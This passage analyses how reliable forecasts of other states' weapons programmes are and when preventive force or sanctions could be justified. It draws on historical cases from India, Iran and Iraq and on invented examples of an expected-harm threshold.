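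British forecasts about India show that even a good intelligence service can have a mixed record. In 1965 British analysts overstated how quickly India could build a weapon. In 1969 they thought a weapons programme unlikely within five years. They promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test, but admitted that India could conceal preparations for a demonstration. By December 1973 they had come close to the truth, suggesting that India might develop nuclear explosives for declared peaceful purposes. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in May 1974, and ministers did not receive the promised warning. India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

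### Three decades of forecasts about Iran

Politicians and officials have forecast an Iranian bomb since the early 1990s:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament | Iran would be able to make a bomb in three to five years. |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister | Iran would have a bomb by 1999. |
| 1995 | American and Israeli officials, speaking to *The New York Times* | Iran could have a bomb in about five years. |
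| 2006 | John Negroponte, US Director of National Intelligence | Iran might have a bomb between 2010 and 2015. |
| 2007 | The US intelligence agencies | Iran would probably be able to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. |
| 2012 | Netanyahu, as prime minister, at the UN | By mid-2013 Iran could be months or weeks from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. |
| 2024 | Antony Blinken, US Secretary of State | Iran was one or two weeks from having enough material for a bomb, if it chose to make it. |

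The forecasts on the list concern different things, so the fact that Iran had no bomb at the end of 2024 does not make them all failures. Peres predicted a finished weapon, and his date passed without one. Blinken was describing how fast Iran could enrich uranium if it decided to, and he may well have been right, since Iran then held a large stock enriched to 60 per cent, not far short of weapons grade. A statement about capability can stay true for years without the state building a weapon. Readers can infer little from it about whether the state will build one, and nothing about whether the state would use it.

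In 2005 US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007 stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not resumed it by mid-2007. It defined the programme as design work and secret enrichment, excluding Iran's declared enrichment. Critics objected that the declared enrichment was the hardest part of making a bomb and was continuing openly. President Bush later wrote that he could hardly have explained an attack on nuclear sites after his own agencies had said there was no active weapons programme. In 2015 the IAEA largely supported the agencies, concluding that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, with some work afterwards but no credible sign of any after 2009.

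The danger was real. Two days before the invasion of Iraq, ElBaradei told the IAEA's board about his visit to Iran the previous month. His *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (ElBaradei 2003) mentioned a pilot plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, part of a development that the agency had learned of only the previous September. Later, sanctions, sabotage, the killing of scientists and the nuclear agreement of 2015 may all have delayed a bomb. People who issued early warnings can therefore say that the warnings prevented what they predicted. That defence is sometimes right, but it also implies that measures short of invasion could gain years, which weakens any claim that only force would do so.

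### Wars urged and not fought

Forecasts that a state will use its weapons are especially hard to check, because governments that believe them may attack first. In *Striking First*, the American political scientist Richard Betts (2003) looks at cases where influential people urged a preventive attack that nobody carried out. In the early 1950s the US Secretary of the Navy, a senator and an Air Force general were among those who favoured attacking the Soviet Union, and officials studied the idea early in Eisenhower's presidency. In the 1960s some officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities.

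The Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons programmes both existed and both succeeded, with China testing a bomb in October 1964. The forecasts were wrong that the weapons would be used and that nothing milder than an attack would prevent it. Betts writes that many people at the time saw Stalin and Mao as fanatics whom no threat could deter, much as they later saw Saddam Hussein. Stalin died within a few years of the proposals to attack him, and Mao became a tacit American ally against Moscow in the early 1970s. Containment and deterrence held until the Cold War ended, and Betts knows of no good example of a preventive war.

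Betts's hardest case is the Rhineland in 1936, when France could have fought a still-weak Germany. He calls it the best imaginable example in favour of preventive war, though he thinks German power and grievances would have outlasted Hitler. The forecasting error was to underestimate the danger, since nobody at the time thought another great war inevitable.

The Soviet and Chinese cases show that a threat can disappear for reasons no forecaster was considering, such as a death or a change of alliance. They are also strong evidence against the claim that war was inevitable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it was possible. If each case had carried an independent 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance of avoiding one in both. The peaceful outcomes are consistent with either a low risk or a serious risk and some luck, and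 the Cuban missile crisis suggests that there was luck. Waiting also risked the spread of nuclear weapons. As early as 1961, British analysts expected China's nuclear policy to influence whether India built a bomb.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

States hide weapons programmes, and sometimes they hide that they have none. Iraq concealed much of its earlier nuclear work until 1995, when Saddam's weapons chief defected and documents came to light. It then remained ambiguous about what it still had, partly to deter Iran. Only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy stocks, so even a well-placed spy might have sincerely reported that the weapons existed.

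Deception makes it hard to know what to infer from finding nothing. In 1990 analysts wrongly took a lack of evidence to mean that Iraq had no coordinated programme. The commission of 2005 found that analysts had later made the opposite mistake, in effect requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons and treating contrary facts as further signs of concealment. But a search that finds nothing should lower the estimate if it had any chance of finding a weapons programme. Suppose Estmark thinks it 80 per cent likely that Norland has a secret weapons laboratory, and that an inspection would miss such a laboratory 60 per cent of the time. One clean inspection should lower the estimate to 71 per cent, and five independent ones to 24 per cent. If Norland steers the inspectors away from the same building each time, the inspections are not independent and the later ones count for much less.

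Political pressure is harder to trace. The commission found no evidence that it had altered the assessments of Iraq, and every analyst it asked denied having yielded to any. But people are poor judges of whether pressure has influenced them, and the commission had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence. According to leaked minutes of a Downing Street meeting in July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had returned from Washington with the impression that officials there were fixing the intelligence around the policy. Analysts can also feel pressure without being given instructions. An analyst who has a few weeks to write an estimate during a debate about war knows that his superiors would forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed weapons programme.

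An attack can destroy the evidence that would show whether the forecast was right. In August 1998 the United States bombed the al-Shifa plant in Sudan, which it suspected of making chemical weapons and of having links to Osama bin Laden. Steinberg, who was President Clinton's deputy national security adviser at the time, still thinks the evidence strongly pointed to ingredients for such weapons, but admits in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (2005) that the debate over the plant's purpose was inconclusive. Iraq in 2003 was unusual because the invaders occupied the country and could search it themselves. Even so, a search could show only what Iraq had, not what Saddam would have done later if he had stayed in power.

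The Osirak raid of 1981 is similarly difficult to assess. Betts doubts that Iraq was then close to being able to extract plutonium or enrich uranium, the essential steps towards a bomb, and finds it hard to tell whether the raid slowed the Iraqi programme or spurred it on. If Estmark destroys Norland's laboratories, the two governments will dispute whether the raid prevented a plague or destroyed a vaccine factory. Estmark can make that dispute easier to settle by recording its evidence and its estimate for each of the five claims before the raid, and by giving a copy to someone who opposed it.

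## How probable must the danger be?

Estmark is 90 per cent sure that Norland is making a weapon, but puts the chance that Norland would release it or let it escape at only 20 per cent. Combined with its estimates of whether the weapon will work and be ready within two years, this gives a 7.6 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody acts. Jurists have long disagreed about whether such a chance can justify war, and Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, quote two of them. Samuel von Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German, accepted preventive war only on a "very good moral certainty" that the other side meant harm. Vattel thought a state was justified in forestalling a danger "in direct ratio" to its probability and its seriousness. Vattel's standard is easy to turn into arithmetic and requires less certainty as the danger grows, while Pufendorf's stays the same however serious the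 danger is.

### The expected-harm test

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and *H* the number of people it would kill. Let *e* be the share of that probability that the intervention removes, so that an *e* of 0.3 turns a 10 per cent danger into a 7 per cent one. *C* is the number of deaths to expect from the intervention itself, including retaliation and any wider war, with each possibility weighted by how likely it is. On average the intervention saves *p* × *e* × *H* lives and costs *C*, so it does more good than harm only if

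*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release from Norland's laboratories would kill a million people. A raid would remove only 30 per cent of the danger, since Norland could rebuild, and would cause 20,000 deaths on average, mostly because it might start a war. The raid would then save more lives than it took if the probability of a release were above 20,000 ÷ 300,000, or 6.7 per cent. Estmark's estimate of 7.6 per cent is just above this threshold, so the raid would prevent about 22,700 deaths on average and cause 20,000.

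That calculation compares the raid only with doing nothing. If diplomacy would remove 20 per cent of the danger without killing anyone, the raid's advantage shrinks to 10 per cent, and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Estmark's forecast is far below that. Estmark itself estimated that inspections and sanctions had a 30 per cent chance of success. If they removed 30 per cent of the danger, also without deaths, they would do as well as the raid, and bombing could not be justified however probable the danger was. If Estmark can try diplomacy first and still strike if it fails, it has even less reason to strike now.

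| Invented case | Deaths in the catastrophe | Share of the danger removed | Expected deaths from the intervention | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid compared with doing nothing | 1 million | 0.3 | 20,000 | 6.7% |
| Raid compared with costless diplomacy | 1 million | 0.1 more than diplomacy | 20,000 | 20% |
| Raid to prevent human extinction | 8 billion | 0.3 | 20,000 | 0.0008% |
| The same raid, with the risk of a vast war | 8 billion | 0.3 | 100 million | 4% |

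Some interventions fail the test however probable the catastrophe is. If a million lives are at stake and *e* is 0.3, a raid that would kill more than 300,000 people fails even if the catastrophe is certain. A raid that drove Norland to work faster would also fail, because *e* would be negative.

The formula also counts every death equally, but governments do not. Blum, a Harvard law professor, and Luban accept that a state has a special duty to protect its own citizens. They decline to name an exchange rate between citizens' lives and foreigners' lives, but insist that it is "far from infinite". A cabinet could settle the question by its choice of rate, before anyone had looked at the intelligence. If the million victims would be Estmark's citizens and the 20,000 would be foreigners, counting each citizen as two foreigners would halve the threshold to 3.3 per cent, and counting each as ten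 would lower it to 0.7 per cent.

### When everyone might die

If the pathogen could kill all eight billion people alive, the threshold for the raid falls to about 0.0008 per cent, or one chance in 120,000. Writers who also count the people who would never be born would put it lower still. Almost any forecast of danger would meet such a threshold. Suppose a hundred countries have advanced biology laboratories, and an analyst gives each a one in 100,000 chance of ending the human race. A raid on every one of them would pass the test, with a total expected death toll of two million.

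Replacing the test with a rule that ignores any chance below some cut-off, say one in a thousand, would make the result depend on how analysts describe the danger. They could divide a 1 per cent risk of a fatal release into a hundred separate accidents, each with a chance of one in 10,000. A government that ignored each accident because it fell below the cut-off would ignore the whole risk, which would plainly be a mistake.

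The inputs are the weaker part of the calculation. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a million when the event has never happened, and the analysts who misdated the Soviet bomb by four years were working on a much easier problem. A tenfold error in *p* would rarely change the verdict when a million lives are at stake, but it can change it when eight billion are. Blum and Luban call a moral principle "epistemically unusable" if it requires knowledge that people cannot get in the time they have. They think the instruction to maximise expected benefit often fails this test, because it requires a probability and a value for every outcome of every possible action. One could object that a principle may be true even if nobody can apply it, but they answer that moral principles exist to guide people with limited time and information.

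The calculation for the hundred raids also leaves out the chance that attacking causes extinction, though it counts a tiny chance of extinction if Estmark does nothing. A raid might release the pathogen it was meant to destroy, or draw nuclear powers into a war. If it carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll is 100 million and the threshold returns to about 4 per cent. When extinction is possible whether or not Estmark attacks, the people killed in the raid itself hardly affect the result, which depends on whether the raid removes more of the chance of extinction than it adds. At a *p* of one in 100,000, it removes three chances in a million, so a raid that added four in a million would make extinction more likely.

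The expected-harm test is therefore more useful for rejecting interventions than for approving them. Estmark should drop a planned raid that fails the test even with figures chosen to favour it, but a pass that depends on enormous stakes and a guessed probability is very weak evidence that the raid is justified.

### Precaution on both sides

Governments often avoid stating a probability by appealing to precaution. In environmental policy, the Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Bush administration's 2002 strategy applied similar reasoning to war, stating that the risk of inaction grows with the threat. The journalist Ron Suskind later reported that Vice President Cheney had gone further in November 2001, saying that if there was a 1 per cent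 chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

Cheney's rule would support the raid on Norland even at a *p* of 1 per cent, when the raid would save 3,000 lives on average and cause 20,000 deaths. The rule has some merit for measures that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as questioning the scientists or watching a border. But it treats a small probability of danger as a large one without doing the same for the harm that the response might cause.

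The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to the precautionary principle in general, arguing that acting and waiting both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. Norland's neighbours could invoke precaution against Estmark's raid, since nobody has proved that bombing a pathogen laboratory is safe. The Rio wording partly avoids the problem by asking for cost-effective measures, but that brings back the comparison of costs that precaution was supposed to make unnecessary. A modest version of the principle still holds. When two courses look about equally good, Estmark should prefer the one it can reverse, such as sanctions, which it can lift if they turn out to be a mistake.

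### What a warning is worth

Estmark's 90 per cent confidence in the weapon may be too high. Suppose that one suspected programme in ten is dangerous, and that evidence such as odd purchases, closed sites and defectors' stories flags 90 per cent of the dangerous programmes and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a hundred suspected programmes, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and eighteen of the ninety harmless ones. Only a third of those 27 programmes would be dangerous, even though the evidence flags nearly all the dangerous ones.

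If one in five dangerous programmes would end in catastrophe, a flagged programme has a one in fifteen (6.7 per cent) chance of causing one, which is exactly the threshold for the raid. An analyst who reads "flagged by a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous programmes" as "90 per cent likely to be dangerous" would put the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent and wrongly conclude that it is well above the threshold.

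More evidence helps if it is independent. A second warning with the same error rates would raise the chance that the programme is dangerous from 33 to 69 per cent, and a third would raise it to 91 per cent. But three reports from one informant should count as one, as American intelligence agencies learned in Iraq.

The starting figure of one in ten matters just as much, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Among states that have expelled inspectors, half might have dangerous programmes, in which case a programme in that group would be 82 per cent likely to be dangerous after a single warning. Estmark will want to compare Norland with those states, while Norland will want to be compared with every country that makes vaccines. They should agree on the comparison before they look at the evidence, because afterwards each side can choose the group that supports its case.

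### Dipert's threshold

The philosopher Randall Dipert thinks the debate over preventive war has paid too much attention to what is true and too little to what a government can know. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do so again. A delivery man tells you that the neighbour has received a mortar. The police will not help, you have no defence once he fires, and disabling the weapon would probably kill him. Dipert thinks that if your grounds for believing all this are strong enough, you may attack first, even though you do not know whether he will fire tomorrow or next month.

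He sets four factual conditions for a state. The threat to its existence must be substantial, an attack must be coming eventually, the attack must be unjustified, and waiting must seriously increase the risk. The government must also have strong objective grounds for believing that each condition is met. The evidence must be overwhelming, the attack must be "all but certain", and a reasonable search must have found no substantial evidence to the contrary. The government must also have good reason to trust its sources because they have usually been right before. A more serious threat lowers the threshold somewhat, but an attack that is merely "somewhat likely" is never enough.

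The requirement that waiting be dangerous follows from the requirement of knowledge. Governments can't predict the future perfectly, but they usually learn more as time passes and can correct their mistakes. An early attack gives up that chance. Dipert argues that the less certain the forecast, the greater the harm from delay must be before an early attack makes sense.

He suggests two ways of finding the threshold. One is to look at defensive wars that most people accept as just and ask how reliable the evidence was when they began. Governments once went to war because of hand-carried letters that an enemy could have forged. If such evidence was enough to show that an attack had happened, he thinks equally reliable evidence should be enough for an attack that is still to come. Modern surveillance makes such evidence more common. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because other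 people can confirm an event that a messenger reports, but satellites cannot detect a decision that Velda's president has not made.

Dipert also used a computer simulation, in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between attacking and keeping the peace. It was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating the other but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Some players mostly answered attacks in kind. Others, the preventive players, also struck first when their opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, and sometimes struck by mistake. After thousands of rounds, the preventive players often did better, and in some versions total destruction was lower. When much more than about 10 per cent of preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction rose, even where the preventive player kept an advantage. Dipert infers that a government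 would need to be right roughly 90 per cent of the time.

Dipert presents this as a reply to the fear, shared by Luban, that a general permission would multiply wars. The reply is limited because the program gave its players foresight and set their error rate, so the results show what would happen if governments were that accurate, without showing that they can be. An attack one or two moves away is also closer to an imminent attack than to the distant attacks that preventive war is meant to stop. Dipert himself reports that the 10 per cent figure was highly sensitive to the values he put in.

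Even so, 90 per cent is a useful comparison. If Estmark attacked every programme its evidence flagged, two attacks in three would hit harmless programmes. To reduce that to one in ten while still catching 90 per cent of the dangerous programmes, the evidence could flag only about one harmless programme in ninety, instead of the eighteen it flags in the example.

Dipert's verdict on Iraq shows how much the threshold leaves to judgement. He thinks it was rational in 2003 to be morally certain that Iraq had chemical weapons, though it had none, but he doubts that such weapons were a grave enough threat. For biological and nuclear weapons, he thinks the case almost certainly fell short. By his own rule about sources, even the belief in chemical weapons is doubtful, because the intelligence agencies had badly misjudged Iraq in 1990.

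### Proof of facts and proof of risk

Courts have more practice than governments in deciding how much certainty to require. In most civil cases in the English-speaking world, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges dislike putting a number on this standard, but the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as releasing a guilty one, a court should convict only when guilt is at least 91 per cent likely.

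The expected-harm test uses the same reasoning as this reading of Blackstone, and reaches 6.7 per cent only because a million lives are at stake. The two figures also measure different things, because a court asks whether something has happened, whereas *p* is the chance that something will happen. A person can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a risk is small. For example, someone who watches a man load one bullet into a six-chamber revolver and spin the cylinder knows that the chance of a shot is one in six.

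Estmark should therefore meet a high standard of proof on the factual question of whether Norland is breeding a pathogen as a weapon. A threshold of 90 per cent would be close to the criminal standard. Estmark should use the expected-harm test for the forecast of whether Norland will release the pathogen, because nobody could honestly be 90 per cent sure of that. Requiring near-certainty about both, as Dipert does, would rule out almost every preventive attack. Accepting 7 per cent on both would lead states to bomb many factories that only make vaccines.

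Vergara gives certainty an even larger role in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, arguing that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain an unjust violation of rights is, rather than how soon it will come. On this view, a war against an enemy who is certain to attack in two years could count as pre-emptive. This doesn't help Estmark, because a 20 per cent chance that Norland will use or lose control of its weapon is far from certain.

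A high standard of proof favours states that are good at hiding, so less proof should be required when the measure does less damage. Reasonable suspicion is enough to request an inspection, and refusing one without a good reason is itself evidence. Economic penalties that hurt ordinary people might require showing that the allegation is more likely true than not. The International Court of Justice has demanded strong proof for military action, even in response to attacks that have already taken place. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. In 2003 the Court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and did not accept the American claim of self-defence.

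### Evidence that a government holds but will not show

Estmark's best evidence may come from a technician inside the laboratories, who would die if Norland learned of her. Dipert requires the government to have the evidence when it decides, but not to publish it. Finding the weapon afterwards does not excuse a government that attacked on a guess.

He does give other states a part in testing the evidence. If Estmark cannot persuade a number of like-minded governments, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, that is strong evidence that it has not reached the threshold. This is sensible because people who did not collect the evidence and do not want the war are more likely to notice flaws in the evidence. In 2003 the inspectors exposed the Niger papers as fakes, which they could not have done without seeing them.

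Dipert applies his idea too generously to Iraq. He thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough, although France, Germany and Russia disagreed. But allies who read the same reports do not confirm them independently, and some join a war to please a more powerful ally. Agreement should count for more when it comes from a government that has seen the raw intelligence and has nothing to gain.

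Showing evidence in public is not enough either. Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council in detail, and it was wrong. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans had photographs of launch sites, and the missiles were there. Dipert calls that intelligence excellent, but notes that the missiles were at most a growing threat. He is unsure the naval blockade was justified, because the Soviet leaders could be deterred. Photographs can prove that a state has a capability, but they provide little evidence for the 20 per cent in Estmark's estimate, which concerns what Norland will do.

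Estmark could show its evidence in confidence to two or three governments that oppose the raid and let their analysts question Estmark's analysts. This would put the technician at some added risk, but leaving her story unchecked would also add to the risk for people living near the laboratories. If Estmark will not show the evidence to anyone, outsiders have no reason to treat its 90 per cent figure as more than an assertion.

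### The risk a state has to live with

Blum and Luban ask instead how much danger a state must tolerate. Military force usually moves risk from a state's own citizens to people elsewhere, many of them innocent. If a state were entitled to reduce its own risk to zero, nothing would limit its use of force against threats that are merely possible.

They look for a level of risk below which a state may not use force to make itself safer at outsiders' expense. This cannot be the level the state faced before the conflict, because the Congolese would then have to accept dangers that the Swiss would not. They suggest imagining that you do not know which country you will live in and asking what risk would make ordinary life unbearable, remembering that any such risk can justify harming others. They do not carry out this thought experiment, but they expect it to give a range rather than a single number.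 Most people would probably find a 7.6 per cent chance of a million deaths within a few years unbearable, but few would say the same of a 1 in 120,000 chance, even of extinction, if avoiding it meant that any country with a laboratory could be bombed.

*Unsatisfying Wars* also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a state should not treat security threats as vastly worse than other dangers of similar size. In the United States, murder and manslaughter killed about 15,000 people a year, while terrorism killed about 65 in an average year, excluding 2001. Yet no president has promised to fight until there are no murderers left. Blum and Luban accept that people may reasonably fear enemies more than criminals, but they suspect that governments favour military solutions partly because foreigners bear much of the harm.

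Past averages are a poor guide to a weapon that has never killed anyone, but the rule can still test whether a government believes its own forecast. If Estmark's cabinet believes there is a 7.6 per cent chance of a plague that kills a million people, it should already be buying masks, building hospitals and paying for vaccines. If it has done none of this and wants only to bomb Norland, it either doubts its forecast or prefers a remedy whose burden falls on other people.

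*Risking aggression* takes a stricter position, arguing that preventive war is always disproportionate and that states must accept some risk of attack for the sake of global peace. "Always" is too strong, because proportionality depends on the same quantities as the expected-harm test, and some combinations of them pass. The prediction that governments will seldom face such a combination is more convincing.

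### When no probability is enough

The expected-harm test compares the number of people a raid might save with the number it would kill. McMahan objects that people who have done nothing wrong are not liable to attack, however probable the danger. Killing them might still be justified if it prevented a disaster, but it would wrong them. In his example of a five-year-old boy who will grow up to be a killer, the evidence is better than any government will ever have about another state, yet confining the boy would still wrong him.

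Philosophers of law use a similar puzzle. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, 99 join in killing a guard and one stands aside, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict any of them on that probability alone, because the figure is not based on evidence about what that particular man did. Evidence that closed societies with angry presidents usually want bombs has the same weakness when Estmark uses it against Velda.

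Counting a death that Estmark causes as worse than one it fails to prevent is one way to account for the objection and keep the arithmetic. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold for the raid on Norland rises from 6.7 to 67 per cent. At fifteen times, the threshold reaches 100 per cent and the raid can never pass. But with eight billion lives at stake, the threshold is only about 0.0125 per cent even at the higher weight. Anyone who thinks the rights of the innocent hold even then must treat them as absolute, which McMahan does not.

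McMahan also considers who is to blame for a false alarm. Suppose a man wrongly makes a credible threat as a bluff, and his victim reasonably believes it and fights back. McMahan thinks the bluffer bears the main responsibility and may not defend himself, unless perhaps the response is out of proportion to the threat. A president who tried to frighten Estmark by hinting at weapons he did not have could therefore become liable to attack. That reasoning does not extend to a conscript guarding an empty laboratory, because he has threatened nobody.

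## Choosing the means: sanctions, sabotage and military strikes

Even if Estmark is right about the danger, it may choose the wrong remedy. Necessity rules out a measure if a less harmful one would avert the danger equally well, so Estmark's cabinet has to compare the raid with the alternatives. Its options, from mildest to most severe, are to refuse to sell what the programme needs, impose sanctions, stop ships, sabotage the programme or bomb it. The more severe measures are harder to justify legally, and the evidence that they work is not consistently stronger.

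### Refusing to trade

No general rule obliges one state to sell to another, so Estmark needs no mandate to stop selling fermenters to Norland or pumps to Velda. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Trade treaties may promise access to markets, but the rules of the World Trade Organization make exceptions for nuclear materials and for emergencies in international relations. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can check how they use it.

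Export controls need cooperation among suppliers, because a buyer refused by one can go to another. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell certain goods only under conditions. A similar body has covered chemical and biological equipment since 1985, and the United States now restricts sales of advanced AI chips in much the same way.

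The moral objection to export controls is that they can also block peaceful uses, since the same fermenter can grow a pathogen or a vaccine. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons promise their members access to peaceful technology, and many poorer states see the suppliers' groups as cartels that break this promise. A refusal to sell can also lead to deaths if Norland's hospitals go without medicines that its factories would have made.

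Export controls have had mixed results. *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reviews Nicholas Miller's book on American non-proliferation policy. One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, cites accounts in which the Nuclear Suppliers Group had little effect before the 1990s. Another, Jayita Sarkar, points out that Washington struggled to control the nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s, when its allies France and West Germany were among the sellers.

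Controls on goods also do little to stop knowledge from spreading. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer questioned a physicist at CERN, who said that everything he told the engineer was in the published literature. According to Erkman and colleagues, the details of the American calutrons had been public since the 1940s and 1950s, and Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design from CERN's. Export controls can delay a determined state by making it build what it would rather buy, but they seldom stop it.

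### Sanctions and the law of countermeasures

Most of the measures Estmark's treasury wants to take against Norland are also retorsion. Estmark may end aid, close its markets to Norland and forbid its banks to deal with Norland's, unless it has promised not to. The United States had made such a promise to Nicaragua in a friendship treaty, and the International Court of Justice held that its 1985 embargo broke that treaty.

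Freezing the reserves that Norland's central bank keeps in Estmark is a harsher step, because international law generally protects state property of this kind. Estmark would have to defend the freeze as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in 2001:

- **Prior breach.** The target must actually have broken an obligation. A state that acts on a mistaken belief commits a wrong itself.
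- **Purpose.** The measure must aim to make the target comply, and has to stop when it does. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- **Notice.** The state must first call on the target to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- **Proportionality.** The measure must be commensurate with the injury suffered.
- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, the state must choose measures that let it resume its own obligations later.
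- **Limits.** Countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

The International Court of Justice has enforced the proportionality condition. In the 1990s, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water on their shared border. The court agreed that Hungary had broken their treaty, but held that taking so much of a shared river was disproportionate.

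Velda has broken no obligation, so Estmark cannot take countermeasures against it and is limited to retorsion. Norland's secret weapon does breach a treaty. As the neighbour most exposed to the pathogen, Estmark could plausibly claim to be an injured state. The Commission left open whether states that have suffered no injury may also take countermeasures. Many governments strengthened the case that they may by freezing Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

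Estmark would have a weaker legal case if it also punished foreign companies for trading with Norland. It could not justify these "secondary sanctions" as countermeasures, because the companies' home states have breached no obligation. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden its companies to obey certain American secondary sanctions. Such sanctions are still among the most effective a financial power can impose, because few banks will give up access to dollars to keep a customer in a small country.

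### Threatening sanctions and imposing them

Sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme that is already under way. They succeeded in only three of 22 cases in Miller's book, according to Fuhrmann's review. They failed against South Africa between 1975 and 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out most of the effect. Governments consider the likely penalties before starting a programme, and one that depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat never starts. Nobody counts that as a success for sanctions. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions are imposed on the states least likely to yield to them.

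Suppose 30 states want nuclear weapons. Twenty depend on American trade and protection, and give up because they expect sanctions. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in ten, although the threat and use of sanctions together stopped 21 of the 30 states.

Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws that required penalties. From then on, dependent states were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and the new programmes came from regimes with few such ties. *Nicholas Miller*, published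 by Brown University, reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had started theirs before Congress acted, and both gave in. Sanctions can also surprise a government by being heavier than it expected, for example because many countries join in. Fuhrmann thinks this helps to explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down.

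The reviewers accept that the threat of sanctions matters, but several doubt that anyone can separate its effect from those of the NPT and the suppliers' group. The NPT came into force in 1970 and the group formed a few years later, so both overlap with the American laws. Miller allowed for whether each state had ratified the NPT and found much the same pattern. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may have changed the behaviour of all states, including those outside it. Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also rejects Miller's view that rewards work less well than penalties, arguing that France and Pakistan had no reason to change course for rewards they expected to get anyway.

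Sanctions also fail if the target doubts they will ever end. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller lists occasions when the United States gave other governments reason for this doubt. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 and remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its own in 2003, and eight years later NATO's bombing helped overthrow its ruler. In 2018 Washington left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. So before Estmark imposes sanctions on Norland, it should be able to state exactly what Norland must do to have them lifted, and should have the votes in its own parliament to lift them.

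### What sanctions do to civilians

Whether sanctions are more humane than an air raid depends on how they affect food, medicine and wages. A review of Agathe Demarais's book *Backfire* (2022) reports that imposed sanctions, especially those with broad aims, rarely win concessions, and cites Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. If sanctions rarely work, it is hard to justify any poverty they cause.

Iraq is the best-known case. The Security Council imposed a near-total embargo in August 1990, so its legality was not in question, but an embargo without a mandate would have much the same effects. The sanctions impoverished the country, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian programme there resigned in protest at the suffering. A 1999 survey suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of Iraq, and campaigners spoke of half a million dead children. That figure is probably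 false. Later surveys found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier figures.

In a larger study, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, Francisco Rodríguez and two colleagues estimated that unilateral sanctions were associated with about 560,000 deaths a year worldwide. They found no clear effect for UN sanctions. Governments tend to impose sanctions on countries already in political or economic crisis, so it is hard to tell how many of these people would have died anyway. Even a tenth of the estimate would be more deaths than most air raids cause.

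Sanctions also raise McMahan's objection about liability. A nurse in Norland has done nothing to lose her right to insulin, yet sanctions put pressure on her government partly by causing her distress. Estmark can reduce the harm by exempting food and medicine and by penalising officials and the companies that supply the laboratories. Exemptions often fail because banks refuse lawful payments rather than risk a fine. Narrow sanctions spare more people but put less pressure on the government. When Estmark compares a raid with sanctions, it has to count the deaths each would cause.

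### Stopping ships

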